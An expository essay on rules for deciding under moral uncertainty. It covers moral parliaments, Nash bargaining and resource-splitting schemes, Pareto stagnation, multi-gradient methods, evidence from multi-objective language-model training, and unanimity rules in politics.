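Much therefore depends on the parliament's rules of procedure, which are incomplete. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that invites readers to help complete them, notes that delegates are not supposed to blackmail one another but that nobody has fully specified what this rules out. There is also no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord suggest that specifying the parliament completely may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also show that several other methods are parliaments with unusual rules. Following one's most probable theory gives the largest party absolute power, while MEC has the delegates score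 every option honestly and picks the one with the highest total. Under the Pareto-only rule, the parliament could replace the status quo only by a motion that some delegates support and none oppose, so even the smallest party could block a change.

Voting can also lead to cycles, which the Pareto-only rule avoids. Suppose an agent has credence one third in each of three theories. The first ranks three options X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A parliament that considered one pair at a time could move from X to Z to Y and back to X. Under the Pareto-only rule, the agent would keep whichever option it already had, because every swap is worse on at least one theory. Newberry and Ord call the parliament's intransitivity a major defect but think it is nearly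 unavoidable for an approach that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, excessively timid, or intransitive.

### Bargaining over gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. They use the Nash bargaining solution, the standard account in economics of which agreement a group of bargainers should reach. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's credence in theory *i*, and let *d*ᵢ be that theory's score at the *disagreement point*, which stands for what happens if the bargaining fails. Among the options that score at least *d*ᵢ on every theory, the agent chooses the one with the highest *Nash product*,

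N(*x*) = Π (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ.

The agent takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raises it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. Requiring options to score at least *d*ᵢ is a Pareto condition. The product then ranks the options that meet this condition, which the Pareto-only rule never does.

Suppose the disagreement point is the foundation's current plan. Because the credences are equal, the foundation can just multiply the two gains, which gives 4 for A, 4 for C and 9 for D. B falls below the floor on the second theory. Bargaining therefore selects D from the three plans that the Pareto-only rule permits. If lotteries are available, choosing B with probability *q* and D otherwise gives a product of

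(3 + 7*q*)(3 − 4*q*) = 9 + 9*q* − 28*q*²,

which is highest when *q* is 9/56, or about 0.16. The expected scores are then about 4.13 and 2.36.

None of this requires an exchange rate between the theories. Multiplying all of the second theory's scores by five moved B from first place to last among the alternatives under MEC. Here it multiplies every product of gains by five, which leaves the choice unchanged. It also doesn't matter whether the agent treats two versions of a theory that agree about everything as one theory or two, because a gain raised to the power 0.2 times the same gain raised to the power 0.3 equals that gain raised to the power 0.5.

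Credences affect the choice, but only among plans above the floor. If the foundation has credence *p* in the first theory, the best probability for B is (33*p* − 12)/28, as long as this isn't negative. At a credence of 0.99 it is about 0.74, and it can never exceed 3/4, the most that the expectation version of the Pareto-only rule allows. Without lotteries, the foundation would switch from D to C once its credence in the first theory passed about 0.79, but it would never choose B. So a theory with credence 0.01 can still block B, as it can under the Pareto-only rule. Bargaining from the current plan selects among the improvements, but it doesn't make any more plans acceptable.

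### How the disagreement point affects the result

The disagreement point also determines how strong each theory's bargaining position is. If a breakdown would cost a theory little, its representative can hold out for more. With equal credences and lotteries available, three of the baselines discussed earlier give the foundation the following results:

| Disagreement point | Scores there | Probability of B (otherwise D) | Expected scores |
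|---|---|---:|---|
| Current plan | 0 and 0 | 0.16 | 4.13 and 2.36 |
| Worst available score on each theory | 0 and −1 | 0.29 | 5.00 and 1.86 |
| Random dictator | 5.5 and 1.5 | 0.37 | 5.56 and 1.54 |

Lowering the second theory's fallback from 0 to −1 lowers its expected score in the final agreement by half a point, even though the available plans stay the same.

An option that nobody would choose can have a similar effect. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism for all sentient creatures or utilitarianism for humans only. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both theories, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and a project to eradicate a disease scores 15 and 9. Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory,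 which is 10 and 0. The disease project then wins because the product of its gains over that point is 5 × 9 = 45, while the product for each of the other options is zero.

Now a fourth applicant proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. This proposal scores −50 and 0, which lowers the disagreement point to the same values. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project has 65 × 9 = 585, so adding a terrible application has changed which of the good ones wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to take the worst scores from the Pareto-efficient options only, which would keep the disagreement point at 10 and 0.

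### Fanaticism and the case for MEC

Bargaining resists fanaticism because assigning larger numbers to everything doesn't give a theory more influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Under MEC, a credence of one in a million that they are sentient could commit her to spending nearly all her time and money on them. Suppose instead that she uses bargaining to choose between just two options, helping insects or helping humans, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score. The Nash solution then gives each option a probability equal to her credence in the theory that favours it, so the probability that she helps insects is one in a million.

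This protection can fail if the disagreement point is very bad for the more probable theory. Suppose a theory with credence 0.99 scores two options at 1 and 0, and a theory with credence 0.01 scores them at 0 and 1. If the disagreement point scores −1,000 on the probable theory and −1 on the improbable one, the Nash solution is the second option, because choosing it reduces the probable theory's gain only from 1,001 to 1,000 but doubles the improbable theory's gain from 1 to 2.

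Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have two main complaints about bargaining, one of which concerns the kind of caution it involves. Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Because logarithms rise more and more slowly, this favors options that do fairly well on every theory. That seems attractive for someone like James, who has money to give away and can't tell whether fighting poverty or helping animals does far more good. Many people in his position feel drawn to splitting the money, but under MEC he should usually give everything to one cause, unless the value of each extra pound falls as he gives more.

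The Nash solution can support a split, but it ranks a split no higher than having James toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winner, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. The expectation version of the Pareto-only rule has the same weakness.

Their other complaint is that the result depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a million dollars either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has credence one half in utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and one half in common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. The four combinations have these scores:

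| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The theories conflict on both decisions. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. Nobody can bargain over a whole lifetime's decisions at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. MEC gives the same answer whether the decisions are considered separately or together, if the two issues are separable on each theory.

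These complaints led Greaves and Cotton-Barratt to conclude tentatively, in a 2023 working paper, that MEC is superior to bargaining. In the abstract of their 2024 article, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of MEC that puts the theories on a common scale by comparing the structure of their scores.

### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Some philosophers take the wish to split donations more seriously. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, treats the theories as property owners. If a donor has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, the first theory's representative controls 60 per cent of the money and the second's controls 40 per cent. Each representative can spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the other. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling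 and dealing*, explores a similar scheme, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop it further. The 2025 paper notes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

The scheme gives a reason for taking the disagreement point to be whatever would happen if each representative spent its own share. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which holds that creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the value of her donations is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* under utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* under anti-natalism.

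If the representatives spend their halves separately, one funds fertility and the other funds contraception, so the effects cancel out and both theories score the result 0. If they agree to spend everything on bed nets, the score is 3 on both, which gives the highest Nash product. Multiplying anti-natalism's scores by ten would not change this agreement, but under MEC the donor would then put everything into contraception. A Pareto-only rule would also permit the move to bed nets if its baseline were the even split. But if the donor were already giving everything to the fertility charity, the rule would forbid the switch to bed nets, because utilitarianism's score would fall from 10 to 3.

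Contracts can also cover later decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, a donor with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now and will have another 100 later. One project available now is worth 10 points per unit on the first theory and 1 on the second, while one available later is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second. The alternative each time is worth 2 points per unit on both theories. If each theory's representative spends half the money each time, the total is 750 points on each theory. If they agree that the first theory's representative will control all the money now and the second's will control all of it later, the total is 1,100 on each.

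Lloyd doesn't use the Nash product to settle such contracts, partly because it penalizes theories that are averse to risk. Suppose the health theory in the 60:40 case values a donation by the square root of its size, while the other theory values its share proportionally. If the random dictator is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. Lloyd instead considers how each theory ranks the Pareto-efficient agreements that leave nobody worse off than no deal, and picks the agreement whose lowest rank under any theory is highest. This works even for theories that don't rank lotteries by their expected scores, but it needs a natural way to measure what fraction of the possible agreements a theory ranks below a given one.

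Ownership makes less sense when there is nothing to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with credence 0.1 in a theory on which he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. One extension of their account gives each theory a lottery ticket, so there is a 10 per cent chance that he should push the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this extension, and one of them finds it "wildly unattractive". Under another extension, the agent does whatever has the highest probability after the bargaining, so he does not push the man. But this has the same drawback as Newberry and Ord's plurality vote, because the representatives bargain over chances they will never get.

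Another objection is that people should not divide their resources in this way when they are uncertain about facts. Lloyd accepts that investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds are on offer are probably making a mistake. He replies that moral uncertainty is different because someone who bets repeatedly on dice can expect their luck to average out, whereas a false moral theory is false in every decision. This weakens one argument for MEC, but it doesn't show that credences should translate into shares of a budget.

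The shares also stay the same if the agent's credence moves from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Lloyd answers that such comparisons between theories are impossible, so the second version is not more demanding than the first. That is a strong claim, and the account becomes less attractive if even rough comparisons are sometimes possible, as they seem to be in Singer's case.

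Kaczmarek and colleagues permit some choices even when a Pareto improvement is available. Suppose someone has saved up for a car and could give the money to a malaria charity instead. Common-sense morality permits either, while a stricter theory requires the gift. Giving everything is therefore better on one theory and no worse on the other, as with Jane's risotto. But the common-sense representative has nothing to gain from a contract, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let the saver spend common-sense morality's share of the money on the car. They regard this as a welcome limit on how much morality can demand. The Pareto-only rule would also let the saver keep the money if keeping it were the baseline, but a policy of avoiding dominated options would not.

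### Separate bargains and inconsistent weights

Hänni and Popper raise a more formal objection based on Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and the disagreement point is 0 on both. In one decision, the options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent may choose between them by lottery. The Nash solution gives each option a probability of one half, so the expected scores are (½, ½). This lottery maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores only if the theories have equal weight.

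In another decision the options score (2, 0) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is again an even lottery, with expected scores of (1, ½), but this is optimal only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. An agent who bargains over the two decisions separately therefore weights the theories differently in each. Like the Pareto-only rule, bargaining fails Harsanyi's requirement of one set of weights for all choices, but it does so by violating independence, whereas the Pareto-only rule violates completeness.

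Even someone who rejects the axiom should care about the inconsistency, because it can lead to a worse result on one theory with no improvement on the other. If scores add up across decisions, the two separate bargains give a total of 1.5 on the first theory and 1 on the second. The agent could instead choose (0, 1) in the first decision and (2, 0) in the second, for a total of 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. According to the first theory, the second decision matters twice as much as the first, but separate bargaining can't take this into account because rescaling a theory's scores never changes a Nash solution.

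The natural reply is that the theories should bargain once, over a policy that covers both decisions. The Nash solution to the combined problem is the policy that scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. This policy is optimal whenever a point on the second theory is worth between one and two points on the first, so a single set of weights can justify both choices. The same reply helps the Pareto-only rule with the foundation's two grants, which the rule forbids separately but permits together.

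However, this answers the objection only if the agent can foresee its decisions. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that considers narrow motions can produce a sequence of decisions that every theory ranks below some other sequence, while one that considers everything at once faces a problem too complex to solve. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the theories instead bargain over all the plans the agent can now decide on. Jenny can easily make both of her decisions together, so she gets the 9 points on each theory. But an agent who faced Hänni and Popper's first decision on Monday, without knowing that the second would arrive on Tuesday, would still settle them at different rates.

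Lloyd's model handles surprises by making the choice that the representatives would have agreed to if they had always had today's evidence and credences. This keeps a donor from being bound by contracts based on outdated beliefs, but it can disadvantage one theory. In Hänni and Popper's case, representatives who had foreseen both decisions would have guaranteed the second theory's option on Monday in exchange for a 7/8 chance of the first theory's option on Tuesday. But nobody foresaw Tuesday's decision, so the agent tossed a fair coin on Monday. If the agent now follows the imaginary contract on Tuesday, the expected totals are 2.25 for the first theory and 0.625 for the second. The second theory gives up most of its chance on Tuesday without having received the guarantee on Monday, and it ends up with less than the total of 1 it would have had from two separate bargains.

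### What bargaining adds and what it assumes

Bargaining can trade a theory's loss on one issue for its gain on another. The Pareto-only rule can do this only if somebody presents the two changes as a package. A parliament can also impose an overall loss on an improbable theory, as when 99 delegates outvote one, so it can correct a bad starting point that the rule would preserve. This is an advantage when the outvoted theory has little credence. It is harder to justify when the delegates represent people, because a person who is outvoted still loses something.

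In exchange, moral parliaments and bargaining require credences, a disagreement point, a procedure for reaching agreement and a decision about which choices to settle together. The Nash solution also requires the relative sizes of the gaps between options on each theory, so it can't handle a theory that only ranks the options. Of these, the Pareto-only rule needs only a baseline.

Bargaining still implies an exchange rate between the theories. Every lottery between B and D in the table of disagreement points is optimal only if a point on the second theory is worth exactly 1.75 points on the first. That rate comes from the available plans, not from anyone's choice, because moving from D to B gains 7 points on the first theory and loses 4 on the second. Without D, bargaining would lead to a lottery between A and B, and the implied rate would be 1.8. In this respect bargaining resembles the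 versions of MEC that normalize scores over the available options.

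## Pareto stagnation: how improvements run out

A foundation that has adopted plan A, C or D can make no further move among the five plans. This is *Pareto stagnation*, in which no Pareto improvement is available, so the Pareto-only rule forbids every change. The theories may conflict over every remaining option, or the agent may simply not have combined its options in the right way.

### Stuck at A and stuck at C

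Plan A scores 1 on the first theory and 4 on the second, and every other plan scores below 4 on the second. Any lottery that might select another plan therefore has a lower expected score on that theory than A does. So no mix of the foundation's five plans is a Pareto improvement on A, and stagnation at A is unavoidable.

The rule also forbids every direct move from C. But a lottery that gives B with probability 1/4 and D otherwise has expected scores of 4.75 and 2, which beat C's 4 and 1 on both theories. Any probability of B from 1/7 to 1/2 would also work. Stagnation at C is avoidable because it comes from considering the plans one at a time.

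The lottery moves the foundation from C to either B or D, although the rule forbids moving to either one directly. The rule then allows no further move. The every-outcome version of the rule forbids the lottery too, so under that version the foundation can't leave C, just as it can't leave A. But if the plans can run side by side, with effects proportional to spending, the foundation doesn't need the lottery. It can spend a quarter of its budget on B and the rest on D and get 4.75 and 2 for certain.

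### The first acceptable plan wins

Suppose the foundation hears of the four alternatives one at a time, in random order, and adopts each one that the rule permits. It always rejects B. It adopts whichever of A, C and D arrives first and then refuses the others, so each has a one-in-three chance of becoming the permanent plan. The expected score is (1 + 4 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67 on the first theory and (4 + 1 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67 on the second. Since D scores 3 on both theories, a foundation that knew D was coming would do better on both, in expectation, by waiting for it than by accepting the first improvement.

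The order matters because every accepted change raises the minimum that later plans must reach. At first, a new plan must score at least 0 on each theory. After A is accepted, it must score at least 1 on the first theory and 4 on the second. These minimums never fall, so a plan that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable, even if it was acceptable at the start and would have been a much larger improvement.

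### How quickly agreement becomes rare

If a random change has a 1 in 2 chance of raising the score on each of *n* objectives, independently of the others, the chance that it raises all *n* scores is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 for two objectives, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for twenty.

The independent case shows how quickly requiring unanimity becomes demanding, but real objectives are rarely independent. Many of the same changes will count as improvements under two theories that both value human welfare, while there may never be a change that counts as an improvement under two theories that value opposite things.

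The Pareto test also becomes harder to pass after each success. Suppose each new plan's score on each theory is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the baseline scores ½ on every theory. A plan that passes closes, on average, half the gap between the old score and the maximum on each theory. With *n* theories, each accepted plan therefore divides the next plan's average chance of passing by 2ⁿ.

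With one theory, the chance that a new plan is accepted falls to about 1 in a thousand only after nine accepted plans, when the average score is already 0.999 out of 1. With ten theories, the chance is about 1 in a thousand from the start. After one accepted plan, it averages about 1 in a million, although the average score on each theory is still only 0.75. The agent has in effect stopped improving, because a typical new plan is now better on only two or three of the ten theories.

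### Searching for a direction

An agent that can design changes, and doesn't just wait for them, has much better prospects. Suppose it can adjust *d* quantities by small amounts, such as its spending on *d* programmes. The *gradient* of objective *i*, written *g*ᵢ, is the list of rates at which the objective's score rises with each quantity. If the agent adjusts the quantities in the proportions given by a vector *v*, the score changes at the rate

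*g*ᵢ · *v* = *g*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *g*ᵢ*d**v**d*.

The adjustment raises every score when *g*ᵢ · *v* > 0 for all *i*. For a given *v*, the vectors whose dot product with *v* is positive form an *open half-space*, which is everything strictly on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. So a small adjustment that raises every score exists exactly when all the gradients lie in one open half-space.

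The foundation's two grants are a simple case. The rule forbids making either grant alone but permits making both. If *v* gives the amounts of the two grants, the theories' gradients are (10, −1) and (−1, 10), and the direction (1, 1) raises both scores at a rate of 9.

A third theory, on which both grants are mildly bad, might have the gradient (−1, −1). The first two gradients plus nine times the third add up to (0, 0). So whatever *v* the foundation chooses, the first two rates of change plus nine times the third add up to zero. The three rates can't all be positive, so no adjustment of the two grants improves all three scores.

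In general, a joint improvement is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the gradients is zero. The argument from the example shows that such an average rules out a joint improvement. For the converse, let *m* be the shortest vector among all the weighted averages, and suppose it isn't zero. Then *g*ᵢ · *m* is at least *m* · *m* for every *i*, because otherwise shifting a little weight to *g*ᵢ would shorten the average. Since *m* · *m* is positive, moving in the direction *m* improves every objective. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves both halves, and an established training method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), uses this shortest vector as its direction.

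The condition covers adjustments that raise every score, while a Pareto improvement may leave some scores unchanged. A theory that is indifferent to all the adjustments has a gradient of zero, which lies in no open half-space. The agent can leave that theory out of the calculation, much as Jane can order the risotto even though one of her theories is indifferent between the dishes.

### The odds for random gradients

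Wendel's theorem gives the probability that random gradients all lie in one half-space. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state its two conditions. Reversing any of the gradients must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and no *d* of them may be linearly dependent, except with probability zero. When there are more objectives than dimensions, the probability is

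*P* = [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(*n* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things from *n* − 1.

The reason is easiest to see with three objectives in two dimensions. For each objective, a line through the origin separates the directions that improve it from those that worsen it. Three such lines cut the plane into six regions, each with a different pattern of improvement and worsening. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns for three objectives, so six of the eight are achievable. Because reversing any gradient leaves the probabilities unchanged, the pattern in which all three objectives improve is as likely as any other to be among the six. The probability that some direction improves all three is therefore 6/8, or 3/4, as the formula gives.

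If the objectives don't outnumber the dimensions, every pattern is achievable and a joint improvement is certain, because the agent can choose a rate of improvement for each objective and solve the resulting equations for *v*. When there are more objectives, *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the formula as the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 20 objectives and 10 dimensions, the chance of at most 9 heads in 19 tosses is exactly one half.

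| Objectives | Chance that all approve of one random change | Chance that some direction in 10 dimensions improves all |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 91% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 3% |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 0.05% |

Searching for a change that improves every objective helps a great deal, but only while there are fewer than about two objectives per dimension. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that success goes from almost certain to almost impossible near that ratio, and that the switch becomes relatively sharper as the number of dimensions grows. With 1,000 dimensions, an agent could almost certainly improve 1,800 random objectives together, but almost certainly not 2,200.

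This suggests that a practical remedy for stagnation is to find more things to adjust. A foundation that can vary only the split between two grants has less room for agreement than one that can also change their timing, location and terms. The extra adjustments help only if they affect the objectives. However many dimensions there are, they won't help if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they might when one person wants another to do badly.

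The calculation also describes only the first step from an arbitrary starting point. As the agent uses up the joint improvements, it moves towards points where the gradients cancel out, so the gradients are no longer random in the way the theorem requires.

### Where small steps end

A point is *Pareto-stationary* if some weighted average of the gradients there is zero. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, give an example with one adjustable number θ and two losses to reduce, ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². The first loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the second at θ = 1. At θ = ½ the gradients are ½ and −½, so their average is zero. Every other value from 0 to 1 is also Pareto-stationary, with different weights.

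Suppose an agent starts at θ = 2 and follows the Pareto-only rule. If it takes very small steps, it moves down to θ = 1, the second objective's ideal point, and stops there because going further would raise the second loss. The rule also allows it to jump straight from θ = 2 to θ = 0, the first objective's ideal point, because that lowers the first loss from 2 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged at ½. Where the agent ends up can therefore depend as much on the size of its steps as on the order in which options arrive.

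A Pareto-stationary point need not be Pareto-efficient. According to *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026), stationarity is necessary for a point to be locally optimal, in the weak sense that no nearby point is better on every objective. It isn't sufficient, and it implies nothing about points further away. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That is too strong, because there may be a point that is better on every objective but can only be reached by first making some objectives worse.

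Varam and AlHajri built a two-dimensional test problem with this feature. One loss has two low points, and the other loss is at its minimum at only one of them. From three starting points, MGDA and four other standard methods all stopped where the second loss was still above its minimum. Varam and AlHajri's method, Priority-Constrained Descent, reached the point that minimizes both.

The method treats one objective as primary and follows its gradient as closely as it can while requiring some progress on the others at each step. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, this requirement makes the method follow the secondary objective at the primary one's expense. The Pareto-only rule would forbid that step, even if the full sequence of steps left neither objective worse off. This stagnation is avoidable, as at plan C, but here the missing option is a distant point rather than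 a lottery. An agent that applied the rule to whole plans could reach that point if it knew the point existed.

### Evidence from training language models

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The models have billions of adjustable parameters and only a handful of rewards, so the dimension count suggests that many changes should improve every reward at once, at least at first.

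Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the gradients of the two objectives during training. In all four versions of their method, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for most of the 100 training steps. Two versions had no recorded conflicts. The other two, which achieved higher rewards on both objectives, had conflicts only late in training, and the full method corrected for them in an average of 6.5 per cent of updates. This is what we would expect if easy joint gains come first and objectives begin to compete as those gains run out, though the experiment covered only one pair of rewards.

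Even the late conflicts were not stagnation, because some direction improves both objectives unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Fang and colleagues count two gradients as conflicting whenever the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The method still finds a direction that improves both by removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other and adding what remains.

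Different skills seem to conflict even less. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a smaller model on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one after another. With reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers, accuracy rose on all four:

| Skill | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating example answers |
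|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 83.1% | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| Science | 34.9% | 49.3% | 31.1% |
| Logic | 31.0% | 43.0% | 9.0% |
| Coding | 15.0% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

Reinforcement learning changed the model in almost perpendicular directions for different skills, so learning one skill barely affected the others. Training the model to imitate example answers, again one skill at a time, made it worse at all four. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the four sets of examples, imitation improved every skill. Whether objectives seem to conflict can therefore depend on how the agent makes its changes as well as on the objectives themselves.

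Rewards disagree more often when compared on individual responses. *GD²PO* (2026) measures how often a response scores above average on some rewards and below average on others. On a task that required calling software tools, this happened more often early in training with three rewards than with two. *GPDPO* (2026) tracks the share of response pairs in which neither response is a Pareto improvement on the other, and uses the pairs on which the rewards agree as extra training signals. This reduced conflict and increased the reward the model earned for correct answers.

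It matters whether a training rule works with responses or gradients, because making one response more or less likely is a one-dimensional change, while an update based on many responses can combine changes in many dimensions. He and Maghsudi's method nearly gives each reward a veto. It sets every below-average rating to zero and then uses the lowest rating as the strength of the update, so one unfavourable reward reduces the update to zero. If the method treated each response separately and ten rewards judged responses independently, only about one response in a thousand would have any effect. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) works with the gradients instead, and proves that its update improves every objective unless the model is already at a Pareto-stationary point.

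None of these experiments shows where a strict Pareto-only trainer would stop. Fang and colleagues evaluated their models after a fixed 100 steps, and none of their four versions had run out of joint improvements by then.

### When nothing is an improvement

If the objectives vary enough, there can be no Pareto improvement to begin with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove an extreme case for agents that don't know what environment they are in. The reward a policy would earn in each possible environment counts as a separate objective, so a Pareto improvement must earn at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. If the class of environments includes all the computable ones, every policy is Pareto-efficient, however foolish it seems.

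To see why, suppose a new policy is proposed as a Pareto improvement on an old one. The two policies must choose different actions after some sequence of events. Consider an environment that produces this sequence, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the old policy's action and no reward forever if it doesn't. The old policy does better there, so the new one is not a Pareto improvement. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

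The same reasoning applies to moral theories or people's preferences. If, for every pair of options, one candidate objective ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, no option is a Pareto improvement on any other. Two objectives are enough for this if one ranks all the options without ties and the other ranks them in exactly the reverse order. An agent that gave some credence to every objective it could describe would include two such objectives.

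Leike and Hutter object that Pareto efficiency is too easy to achieve. An earlier proof had shown that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is Pareto-efficient, but their theorem shows that every policy is. A rule against choosing dominated options would therefore permit every policy, while the Pareto-only rule would permit only keeping the current one, because no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it.

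Weighting the environments by probability makes it possible to rank policies again, but Leike and Hutter prove that the ranking depends heavily on the weights. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights makes it nearly optimal. This kind of triviality is therefore a reason to choose the weights carefully as well as to use them.

The theorem doesn't show that realistic sets of objectives are so varied. A person torn between two moral theories need not also consider a theory that favors keeping each of her bad habits. However, economists have found a similar problem with ordinary preferences. In *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2016) considers people whose choices depend on circumstances, such as what they already own. One approach is to treat each person as a set of selves and count a change as a benefit to the person only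 if no self objects. Mandler shows that there can then be so many Pareto-efficient distributions of goods that every distribution close to an efficient one is also efficient, and that in some economies every possible distribution is efficient.

Bewley's ticket shows how this happens. If two people both feel about it as his buyer did, the most either would pay is less than the least the other would accept. Whoever has the ticket keeps it, so both allocations are efficient. Because the gap between the buying and selling prices is wide, a small change in circumstances won't lead to a trade.

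Mandler's remedy is to weigh people's gains against one another separately for each group of goods, such as health care or education. If the benefit people get from one group doesn't depend on how much they have of the others, and each extra unit is worth less than the last, exactly one distribution is best. The planner doesn't have to decide how much education health is worth, which the individuals themselves may have been unable to do. But she does have to compare one person's gains with another's, which the Pareto-only rule avoids.

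### Unanimity in politics

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is the classic analysis of unanimity as a political rule. It examines how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Requiring more agreement reduces "external costs", the losses a member suffers from other people's decisions, and under unanimity these fall to zero. But it also raises the costs of reaching a decision, especially near unanimity, where each member can hold out for a larger share of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought a group should minimize the sum of the two costs, which for most decisions means requiring less than unanimity. They gave unanimity a special role in choosing the decision rules themselves, which is also relevant to whether the Pareto-only rule could justify replacing itself.

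Neither problem applies neatly to moral theories. A theory doesn't hold out for better terms, so unanimity is easier to reach for a single agent than for a parliament. A theory also doesn't suffer when the agent overrules it, so there is less reason to give it a veto.

Critics replied that unanimity is not neutral, because it protects whatever is already in place. The political theorist Brian Barry discussed passengers in a railway carriage that the company has not marked as smoking or non-smoking. If smoking is allowed unless everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can impose smoke on all the others. If it is banned unless everyone agrees to allow it, one objector can stop everyone else from smoking. Either way, some passengers impose on others, and the choice between these unanimity rules only determines which side has to ask for permission.

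The political scientist Douglas Rae made a related point by asking how often a member gets her way. Suppose each of five members is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. If changes require unanimity, a member gets her way whenever she opposes a proposal, but when she supports one, all four others must support it too, so she gets her way 1/2 + 1/32 ≈ 53 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, she needs at least two of the other four to agree with her, which happens 11/16 ≈ 69 per cent of the time.

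This comparison treats missing a change she wants as at least as bad as getting one she doesn't want. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs include only harms from other people's decisions, so a harmful status quo that nobody has voted for doesn't count in the same way. The defence of the Pareto-only rule relies on a similar asymmetry, since it counts losses from the baseline but not forgone gains.

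### Is stopping the right response to disagreement?

A supporter of the rule might accept all this and argue that the agent should stop. If every remaining change is a loss on some candidate objective, and the agent can't weigh the objectives against one another, it has no basis for saying that any change would make things better.

This defence doesn't cover avoidable stagnation. A foundation stuck at C could still choose the lottery between B and D, which is better than C on both theories. An agent with few objectives and many things to adjust should suspect a poor search if it gets stuck early, since that is more likely than a deep conflict between its objectives.

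The theories disagree about moving from A to D, and just as much about moving from D to A. Their disagreement explains why the foundation can't say that D is better, but not why a foundation that happened to hear of A first should keep it forever. Avoiding losing trades is a good reason not to swap back and forth, but it has nothing to do with respecting disagreement, and the foundation could avoid them just as well by choosing one set of weights and keeping to it.

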